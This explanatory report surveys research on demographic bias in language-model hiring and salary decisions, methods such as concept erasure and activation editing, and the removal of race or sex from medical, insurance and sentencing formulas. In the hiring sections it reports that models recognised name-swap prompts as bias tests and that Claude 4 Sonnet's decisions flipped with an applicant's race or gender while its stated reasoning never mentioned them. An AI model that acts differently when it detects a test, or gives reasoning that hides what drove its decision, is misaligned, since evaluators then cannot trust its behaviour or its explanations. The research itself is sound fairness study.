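Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, generated 100 neutral résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore. They then made 4,000 nameless variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. Language models could identify both gender and ethnicity almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the languages alone. Its F1 score for gender (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.47 with only the languages, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering as well and 0.98 with all four. Such redundant encoding, in which other details reveal a protected attribute, is also why deleting the attribute's column from a dataset doesn't remove the information.

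Because an employer could also delete languages, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, listed only English on all 620 résumés and varied only the descriptions of community work and interests. Open-weight models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but their accuracy with faint clues ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, depending on the model. Both teams chose clues that were linked to a group, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less.

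### Changing only the name

To test whether a model uses protected information, researchers change one clue and keep the rest of the application the same. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a typically Black or a typically white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points.

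None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although the two smallest gaps could be due to chance. Most newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo had favoured men by 1.9 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved models towards neutrality. The evidence for the move towards neutrality is weak, because GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap by race or gender but Gemma 4, also from 2026, still favoured Black names.

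Other decisions can show the opposite pattern. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five fairly old models to estimate a salary. On average, the models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. A model could therefore pass a bias test on interview invitations but fail one on salary estimates.

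Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect they measured. In the standard test, where four identical applications differed only in the name, the models ranked all four equally and usually described the request as a test of bias.

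Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts, and a more realistic prompt can bring a bias back. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first confirmed that instructions not to discriminate almost eliminated the gaps in a simple test. When they then added details about the employer, such as the company culture described on Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash invited Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

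The explanations did not help detect the bias. In one test, changing the applicant's race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned either attribute.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the wording of the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language led some models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them.

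### Changing only the dialect

A model that treats names equally may still react to dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues compared tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They inserted each text into a prompt that never mentioned race and measured the probabilities the model assigned to words describing the speaker. They tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

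The models associated the African American texts with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. The newer models gave flattering descriptions when asked directly about African Americans. Training with human feedback had made these open stereotypes more positive but had no clear effect on the hidden ones.

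Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that the problem persists in three models from 2024. The models rated tweets, each written in two dialects, for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between the dialects grew when a model saw both versions together, as it might when ranking applicants. Training one model to give both versions the same ratings reduced the gap for several traits when the model saw each tweet separately, but the improvement was inconsistent in direct comparisons.

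*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a related bias in six open-weight models. When given text in African American English, they tended to continue it in standard English. Neither result shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would judge a speaker.

### What redaction changes

Redacting a name removes the name's effect but not the effect of descriptive wording. Keita and colleagues measured the two separately, because their male versions also used words like "decisive" and their female versions words like "empathetic". Where they detected an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. The researchers had assigned the wording themselves, so the proportions could differ for real applicants.

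Evidence is mixed on whether the remaining clues affect decisions. Tan and colleagues compared each nameless variant with a neutral résumé. Averaged over 18 models, the highest and lowest group win rates differed by about 6.5 percentage points. Chinese men did best, and Indian and Malay applicants tended to do worst. When the stated language was the only difference, the Chinese version won most often in all four models tested. None of the job advertisements required a language, though an employer in Singapore might still value Mandarin.

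Chen and Xiao, by contrast, found that ethnic background changed scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100, even though the models could often infer it. They also showed that forcing a model to choose between two résumés can create an apparent bias. Minority versions seemed to win only 0.39 times as often as Anglo ones, but the models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and the disparity vanished when they could declare a tie. Tan and colleagues allowed ties and reversed the order of each pair, so this flaw can't easily explain their result.

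Redaction can also fail when the protected information has already influenced the wording of a text. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real profiles, combining each profile with 40 names. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered nouns, for instance by changing *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*. A simple classifier could still reliably distinguish the résumés written for men from those written for women, because the models had chosen slightly different neutral words. Traces of Turkish or German ethnicity were much weaker.

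### Erasing a direction

A designer can edit the network's activations instead of the text. An activation here is the whole vector of numbers that one layer computes for an input. If the average activations for men and women differ, a linear classifier can use the difference to predict a person's gender.

Linear concept erasure finds the directions in which activations vary with the attribute and removes them. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this works exactly when every group has the same average activation. No linear predictor can then do better than giving everyone the same answer, as measured by any convex loss, a class that includes the usual measures of error in training. Their method changes the activations as little as possible, in mean squared distance, while making the averages equal:

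$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $x$ is an activation and $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ "whitens" the data, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ keeps only the part that covaries with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from $x$. For an attribute with two values, it removes a single direction out of possibly thousands.

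Suppose a layer computes just two numbers for each résumé, and that half the applicants are men:

| Applicant | Activation | After erasure, if experience is unrelated to gender | After erasure, if 80% of men and 20% of women are experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced man | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (0.4, 0.8) |
| Inexperienced man | (1, −3) | (−1, −2) | (−1.6, −3.2) |
| Experienced woman | (−1, 3) | (1, 2) | (1.6, 3.2) |
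| Inexperienced woman | (−3, −1) | (−1, −2) | (−0.4, −0.8) |

If half of each gender is experienced, the men's activations average (2, −1) and the women's (−2, 1). *MidSteer* (2026) proves that when the data vary equally in all directions, as these already do, erasure subtracts each activation's component along the difference between the averages. This moves every man by (−2, 1) and every woman by (2, −1), which removes the information about gender and keeps the information about experience.

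In the last column, both genders now average (0, 0), as the method requires, but an experienced woman has four times the value of an equally experienced man. A linear hiring model that rewards experience would rank her above him. Anyone who knows that both are experienced could tell from these values which is the woman.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is general. If a task and a protected attribute are related, any edit that equalises the groups' averages both overall and among people with the same task label also destroys the linear signal for the task. Their practical example is a hospital that shares activations from chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide which patients have a chest tube. After ordinary erasure, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

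The alternative from He and colleagues equalises the averages within each diagnosis, which recovered most of the accuracy that a linear model had lost. In the hiring example, it would give equally experienced men and women the same activation, but men would still score higher on average. The designer therefore has to choose between versions of fairness, as with group thresholds.

### Training against an adversary

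Adversarial training removes the attribute while the network is learning. An encoder $f$ computes a representation, a predictor $h$ uses it for the task, and an adversary $a$ tries to recover the protected attribute $z$ from it. Training looks for

$$\min_{f,h}\max_a\Big[L_{\text{task}}\big(h(f(x)),y\big)-\lambda L_{\text{adv}}\big(a(f(x)),z\big)\Big].$$

The adversary is trained to lower its error, $L_{\text{adv}}$, and the encoder is trained to raise it, which penalizes any representation from which the adversary can recover $z$. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much accuracy the designer will give up.

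An adversary can be a nonlinear network, so it can detect patterns that linear erasure ignores. However, the designer has to train the encoder, and an adversary's failure doesn't prove that a stronger one would fail. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE, which applies the same idea to existing activations. RLACE trains a linear predictor against a projection that may remove only a limited number of directions. LEACE uses a formula instead of adversarial training.

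### Editing a model that screens résumés

Karvonen and Marks used a relative of linear erasure on four open-weight models. They ran each model on synthetic texts about people of different races and genders, and took the difference between the groups' average activations as the direction $u$ for each attribute. They then changed every activation $v$ to

$$v'=v-\sum_{d}\big(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\big)u_d,$$

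where $d$ stands for race or gender and $b_d$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If men average 3 along the gender direction and women 1, the edit sets everyone to about 2. Karvonen and Marks did this at every token and in every layer while the model was reading real résumés.

With the Meta prompt, Mistral Small had favoured Black applicants by 11 percentage points. After the edit, the gaps in all four models were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on anonymised résumés that mentioned a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown, even though the directions it used came from different data. A college can also signal prestige, but the edit targeted race, so its success suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

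The cost to general ability, as measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU, depended on the model:

| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

Setting the components to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Where there had been no bias to correct, the midpoint edit changed the share of applicants accepted by at most 1.8 percentage points. An employer that uses a commercial model through an API can't make this edit because it has no access to the activations.

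### Traces that remain or return

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that, after erasure, men have values of −3 or 3 and women have values of −1 or 1, each equally often. A linear classifier trained on these values gives everyone the same answer, but a rule that ignores the sign distinguishes the men from the women perfectly. Later layers of a network can apply such a rule, which is a reason to erase the attribute in every layer. Belrose and colleagues do this in a procedure they call "concept scrubbing". The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the edit, and data from new applicants may differ.

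A system's learned representations can also reflect attributes that were withheld from it. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, removed age and income from survey and census data and then used a self-organising map, a method that places similar records close together. People's positions along one axis of the map had a rank correlation of up to 0.85 with the withheld attributes. More common methods reached at most 0.44, so how strongly a representation reflects a withheld attribute depends heavily on how the system compresses its data. A company that groups customers with such a map could sort them by age even if it had never recorded their ages.

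### When a model needs to recognise a difference

Some tasks require the information that erasure removes. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out that the US military draft applies to men but not to women, so a model that treats them alike will get the law wrong. They also argue that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. They insist on evaluating factual questions, such as who is subject to the draft, separately from questions that depend partly on values, such as which insult is more harmful. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods of reducing bias could make models worse at recognizing such differences between groups.

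*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers another explanation for the poor results. Models may have the relevant knowledge but default to equal treatment when they must identify a difference and decide what follows from it in one step. Separating the two steps improved the results of ten models on four benchmarks. Changing the prompt can help in this way only if the network still represents the difference.

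A designer can limit the conflict by applying an edit only to certain tasks. Karvonen and Marks's method leaves the weights unchanged, so an employer could switch it on to screen résumés and off to answer questions about maternity rights. Dialect may call for the opposite edit. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* steers models' activations along a dialect direction to stop them from "correcting" African American English. This improved the match to the writer's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative did. Erasing that direction might make a model's judgments of speakers fairer, but it would remove the information the model needs to reply in their dialect.

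## What happened when race or sex was taken out of models in use

Medical bodies and a European court have removed race or sex from formulas that hospitals and insurers were already using. Removing an attribute usually brings the estimates for the groups that the formula treated differently closer together. Whether a group benefits depends partly on what a higher estimate leads to, such as earlier treatment or a larger bill, and partly on why the formula distinguished the groups.

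### Kidney function

Doctors judge kidneys by their glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid they filter from the blood each minute. Measuring GFR directly is difficult, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. For the same creatinine level, a formula from 1999 gave Black patients a 21% higher estimate than other patients, according to Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. A 2009 formula reduced the difference to 16%. For a man with a creatinine level $S$ above 0.9 mg per decilitre, it is

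$$141\left(\frac{S}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209}\times 0.9929^{\text{age}}\times 1.159^{B},$$

where $B$ is 1 if he is Black and 0 otherwise.

Researchers had included race because Black participants in earlier studies had more creatinine in their blood at the same measured GFR. The usual explanation was greater muscle mass, but Cleveland Clinic describes a study in which Black patients still had 8.7% more creatinine after the researchers controlled for height, weight, fat-free mass and other measurements. Race therefore stood in for something that affects creatinine but has not been fully identified.

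In 2021, two American kidney organisations recommended a formula fitted without race:

$$142\left(\frac{S}{0.9}\right)^{-1.200}\times 0.9938^{\text{age}}.$$

The next table applies both formulas to a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5. It also includes a cruder fix that some hospitals had already adopted, which kept the 2009 formula and simply dropped the factor of 1.159. The errors are median differences between estimated and measured GFR in a separate sample of 4,050 people:

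| Formula | Estimate if he is Black | Estimate if he is not | Error for Black people | Error for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 20.6 | 17.8 | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, race factor dropped | 17.8 | 17.8 | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, fitted without race | 19.2 | 19.2 | −3.6 | +3.9 |

In this sample, the 2009 formula made Black people's kidneys look healthier than they were, as its critics had said, though it had not done so in the data used to build it. Dropping the race factor made their kidneys look less healthy than they were. This error was larger and affected only Black people. Refitting the formula spread the error across both groups.

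The 2021 formula now gives the same estimate to any two people with the same age, sex and creatinine level, which makes it fairer by one standard. It is less fair by another, because the gap between its errors for Black people and for others has more than doubled. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* objects that the same estimate now corresponds to different measured filtration rates in the two groups. But Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to experience kidney failure, so an error that leads to earlier treatment probably does them less harm than one that delays it.

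A better measurement would ease this conflict. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* notes that race was not associated with accuracy in formulas based on cystatin C, another substance in the blood. A race-free formula using both creatinine and cystatin C was more accurate than the one in the table and had smaller differences between groups. However, laboratories test for cystatin C much less often than for creatinine.

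### Changed diagnoses and lost waiting time

Walther, Winkelmayer and Navaneethan (2022), in *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications*, applied the 2009 and 2021 formulas to national survey data. They estimated that switching to the 2021 formula would change the disease stage of 5.5 million American adults. About 1.0 million Black adults would move to a more severe stage, and 4.5 million adults who are not Black would move to a less severe one. Under the 2021 formula, the share of Black adults with a GFR below 60, a common threshold for kidney disease, rose from 7.1% to 9.9%, while the share among other adults fell from 7.5% to 5.9%.

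Some of those 4.5 million people may get treatment later than before. Walther and colleagues compared complications such as anaemia in people who changed stage and people who did not, but the subgroups were too small for precise estimates. The number of people below the threshold also depends on which race-free formula is used. In *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates*, a European formula put 11.3% of Black adults and 9.0% of white adults below it, more of both groups than either American formula did.

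The clearest measured consequences concern transplants. American patients who are not yet on dialysis start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney when their GFR falls to 20. Under the 2009 formula, the man in the table would have qualified only if he was not Black. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for transplants, required the race-free formula from July 2022. This did not restore waiting time already lost. From 5 January 2023, the network also backdated the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

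Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's effect on 181,314 transplant candidates. HealthDay (2026) reports that by June 2025, 21,119 of them had received credit for extra waiting time. The median credit was 1.7 years, a large gain when the average wait is three to five years. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the people who gained time received a kidney during the study.

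The transplant rate for non-Black candidates changed by 0.6 per 1,000, which was not statistically significant. If the number of kidneys had been fixed, the gain for Black candidates, who made up 31% of the sample, would have lowered the rate for the others by about 2.4 per 1,000. However, the overall transplant rate rose during the study, so the others as a group seem to have been no worse off. Some individuals presumably still waited longer because a Black candidate had moved ahead of them.

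After the initial rise, the rate among Black candidates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund said that the policy had made up for a historical wrong and that getting onto the list remained the challenge. A one-time correction would explain why the gain came all at once. But the rate for other candidates fell at the same pace, so the later decline may have had nothing to do with the policy. Because the study compared rates before and after a single date, it provides reasonable evidence of a sudden jump but poor evidence about the later trend.

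Many Black candidates gained no waiting time. At the Chicago hospital that Obayemi and colleagues studied, 109 of 274 eligible candidates gained between 1 month and 21 years. For another 104, the hospital couldn't find a blood test that proved the delay. Nine had died before the hospital reviewed their cases. Some people had no early test because they learned of their kidney disease only when they needed emergency dialysis.

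The correction also required hospitals to keep race in their records after removing it from the formula, because they needed it to identify the Black patients whom the formula had delayed.

### Lung function

A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out and how fast. Doctors compare the result with a predicted value for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Until recently the standard prediction also depended on race and was lower for Black people. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral predictions, which are in effect a weighted average of the values for different racial groups.

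As an invented example, suppose the old prediction is 3.5 litres for a Black man and 4.0 for a white man of the same age and height, and the new prediction is 3.8 for both. If the Black man breathes out 2.9 litres and the white man 3.1, they reach 83% and 78% of their old predictions, and 76% and 82% of the new one. If a result below 80% counts as impaired, only the white man is classed as impaired under the old predictions, and only the Black man under the new one.

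James Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 what would happen if the whole United States switched. Madhusoodanan, in *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*, describes the study, which drew on the records of more than 350,000 people. Its projections include:

| Outcome | Change for Black people | Change for white people |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | +428,000 people | −1.10 million |
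| Lung function too low for firefighting | +754,000 people | −1.27 million |
| Moderate to severe impairment, as rated for compensation | +638,000 people | −938,000 |
| Disability payments to veterans, per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

Removing race from lung function equations may bring a Black veteran more money, but the same change can disqualify a Black applicant from the fire service. It can also help or harm patients. In one experiment, surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients. Going without surgery could deny some patients a cure and spare others dangerous complications.

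These figures are projections, not observed outcomes, and the firefighting figure includes people who would never apply. The Department of Veterans Affairs questioned the study's estimates and expected a smaller effect, Madhusoodanan reports.

The old and new predictions were about equally good at identifying who had symptoms, went to hospital or died, but their cut-offs differ. The race-neutral version produces more true positives and more false positives among Black people, and fewer of both among white and Hispanic people.

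Later studies of patients' records found changes in the same direction. Epocrates' *Race-neutral equations enhance lung pathology detection in Black patients* (2025) summarises one with 24,662 patients at a Boston hospital. The new predictions moved 19.2% of Black patients from normal to abnormal and 15.0% of white patients from abnormal to normal. The newly abnormal Black patients lost lung function about as fast as those who were abnormal under both versions. This supports the new diagnoses if people with normal results decline more slowly. *Effects from using a race-neutral prediction equation for interpreting spirometry* (2025) reports that the share with abnormal results rose from 9.8% to 11.6% among 155 American service members whom the military had referred for testing before deployment.

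Adoption has been slow because the medical societies can't enforce their recommendation. According to a 2026 podcast from the medical journal NEJM, most American hospitals still use race-corrected spirometers. Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025) write in *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* that replacing the formula in individual laboratories does not fix the assessment of work-related lung damage for disability pay.

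### Where leaving race out does harm

In cancer care, a high risk estimate usually brings a benefit, such as screening or closer follow-up, so a model that underestimates a group's risk can deny its members care. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023), Khor, Haupt and colleagues built four models to predict whether cancer would return after surgery, using data on 4,230 patients. Including race and ethnicity improved predictions for minority patients and made the model fairer by several measures. Khor and colleagues warn that simply omitting race and ethnicity could lead to inappropriate recommendations for those patients.

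Uneven records are one reason this can happen. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients and found that the availability and detail of family history differed by sex, race, ethnicity and language.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 people have a family history of some cancer, and that their risk of getting it is 9% while everyone else's is 3%. The records are complete for white patients but omit half of the family histories of Black patients. White patients with no recorded history have a risk of 3%. Black patients with no recorded history have an average risk of 3.7%, because some of them do have a family history. If there are as many Black patients as white patients, a model without race predicts a risk of about 3.4% for both groups. Doctors who offer screening above 3.5% would therefore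 offer it to these Black patients only if the model included race.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested this idea on colorectal cancer. They compared a model without race with one that included race and let the weight of family history differ between Black and white participants. The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. In the invented example, complete family histories would make race unnecessary, but a hospital can't quickly fill in what nobody recorded.

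Diabetes screening raises a similar problem. Asian Americans tend to develop type 2 diabetes at a lower body mass index (BMI) than white Americans, so the American Diabetes Association suggests considering tests from a BMI of 23 for Asian American adults with another risk factor, compared with 25 for other adults. Using 25 for everyone would miss some Asian Americans at fairly high risk. Lowering the threshold to 23 for everyone would include them without using race, but would also mean testing more people at low risk. That may be acceptable because the test is cheap and safe, whereas operating on more people at low risk would be much less acceptable.

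These cancer studies compared models on existing data. Unlike the transplant study, they do not show what happened to patients after a hospital removed race from a model.

### Car insurance without sex

European insurers had to stop using sex to set prices for new contracts from 21 December 2012. In its *Test-Achats* ruling of March 2011, the EU Court of Justice struck down the exemption that had allowed this, as Pinsent Masons' *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and others* explains. The case began when a Belgian consumer organisation and two individuals challenged a law on life insurance.

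In Britain, the initial effect on young drivers was large. Canadian Underwriter (2013) reports figures from the comparison website MoneySupermarket showing that average premiums rose by 22.1%, or £231, for women aged 17 to 19 and fell by 11.2%, or £184, for men of the same age. Based on these figures, the gap between them shrank from about £600 to £180.

A longer comparison found much less harm to women. Newcastle University (2016) cites an analysis by another website, GoCompare, of 7 million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013. Premiums fell by £146 overall and rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9. Prices were already falling before the ban, so neither set of figures isolates the ban's effect.

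It is also unclear whether the gap between all men and all women grew. WhichCar reports that British men paid £27 more than women before the ruling and £101 more within five years. It suggests that insurers had started to look more closely at factors such as occupation and vehicle, as with a bricklayer who drives a Toyota Hilux. But according to Claims Journal (2012), men were already paying £111 more shortly before the ban. If so, the gap shrank slightly, from £111 to £101.

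Even a wider gap would not prove that insurers were inferring sex from jobs and cars. Bricklayers' vans might cost more to insure, whoever drives them. A researcher couldn't separate the two explanations using average quotes from comparison websites. They would need to estimate the effect of each job and car with and without sex in the model, as in the earlier sports car example.

Banning insurers from using sex can benefit women in some markets. Women live longer than men on average, so an insurer that uses sex will offer a woman a smaller yearly pension than a man for the same money. Removing sex from the calculation should raise her pension, even if it raises her car premium.

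### Sex in criminal risk scores

Suppose that among defendants with a certain record, 40% of men and 25% of women would reoffend, and that 80% of the defendants are men. If nothing else in the data reveals sex, a model without it gives everyone a risk of

$$0.8\times 40\%+0.2\times 25\%=37\%.$$

The men's estimate falls by 3 points and the women's rises by 12. The smaller group's estimate moves further because the larger group makes up most of the average. If a court detains people whose estimated risk is above 30%, it will detain these women although their actual risk is 25%.

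This argument holds only if men and women with the same criminal record reoffend at different rates. An overall difference between men and women is not enough, because it could be due entirely to women's shorter records, which the model already takes into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a risk tool's use of sex in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. The tool, COMPAS, had rated Eric Loomis high-risk, and the judge relied on that rating at sentencing. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company that makes COMPAS keeps its method secret and because the tool takes sex into account. The court rejected his arguments 7–0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

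Both sides in Loomis's case agreed that men reoffend more often on average. The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that considering sex made the score more accurate and served no discriminatory purpose, as MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reports. It also found too little evidence that the sentencing judge had considered Loomis's sex. This second reason is weaker because a judge who relies on a score relies indirectly on whatever went into it.

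The court required future reports to warn judges that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that nobody had yet tested the tool in Wisconsin. The court allowed the score to use sex for the sake of accuracy, although it had no evidence of how accurate the score was in Wisconsin.

### What the attribute stood for

The case for removing an attribute depends on why it improved the predictions. If the attribute compensates for a poor measurement, as with creatinine or missing family histories, removing it leaves the error in place and changes whom it affects, so a better measurement helps more. In car insurance, the attribute is a proxy for behaviour that the model can't observe, and removing it makes careful members of the riskier group better off and members of the safer group worse off.

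The lung predictions came from people whom researchers considered healthy. If past discrimination had lowered the lung function of Black people in those samples, for example through polluted air or poor medical care, the old predictions treated the damage as normal, and removing race corrects a mistake. If their lungs were healthy but smaller for their height, removing race causes healthy people to be labelled as ill. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that low lung function has similar implications for mortality whatever a patient's race. This favours the race-neutral version for predicting deaths, but it doesn't show why the groups differed.

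Even if the explanation were settled, no single formula would be best for every decision. A low GFR estimate helps a patient who needs a transplant, but it can also stop someone from donating a kidney or lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug. If a hospital changes the formula to correct one of these decisions, it also changes the others.

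## What the law requires and forbids

Medical societies could choose whether to keep race in their formulas, but the law largely makes that choice for lenders and employers. It can forbid a model's owner from using an attribute, hold the owner responsible for the model's effect on a group, and forbid the most direct way of correcting that effect. In the United States, all three rules can apply to the same model.

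### Treatment and impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, such as rejecting an applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens one group more than another without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate.

The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact as a form of discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. A power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and the company couldn't show that they predicted who would do the job well. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. A worker first has to show that a practice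 has a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a gap matters if a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. The imaginary bank that approved 50% of group A and 20% of group B had a ratio of two fifths. An employer with those numbers would need a good justification for its test.

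A model that never receives the protected attribute will usually satisfy the rule against disparate treatment, but it can still have a disparate impact through proxies.

### What a lender may use and may know

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 first covered only sex and marital status. Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age two years later, along with income from public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the law through a set of rules called Regulation B.

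Regulation B forbids creditors to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The CFPB left that paragraph unchanged when it amended the rules in 2026. Creditors also can't consider an applicant's refusal to provide this information. Age is a partial exception. Under the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. Apart from age, "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable."

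Separate rules govern collecting the data. A lender generally may not ask about race or sex, but the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5* lists exceptions. Many mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor the lenders, and some lenders to small businesses must record the same facts about the owners. A mortgage lender may therefore hold data on race that it can't use in its decisions, while a credit card company usually has no such data.

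In May 2026 the CFPB reduced the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule leaves out agricultural loans, merchant cash advances and small transactions, and lenders no longer have to report prices or reasons for denial. An outsider can still see that a lender rejected more Black-owned businesses, but will find it harder to work out why without the prices and reasons.

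Lenders that lack data on their applicants' race can estimate the racial makeup statistically, a method the industry calls proxy analysis. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using it to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying that proper guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

### The end of the effects test in lending

For almost fifty years, Regulation B also referred to an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. Under this test, a neutral practice could be illegal if it harmed a protected group more than others, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

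In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under Title VII, but it can change what federal agencies enforce and how they interpret the law. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule stating that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

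The CFPB argues mainly that the wording of ECOA does not cover disparate impact. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act does, largely because that law forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. Those words describe a result, whereas ECOA only forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other attributes. Earlier regulators had based the opposite reading of ECOA on congressional reports, including a 1976 Senate report that cited *Griggs* and invited courts to look at the effects of a lender's practices.

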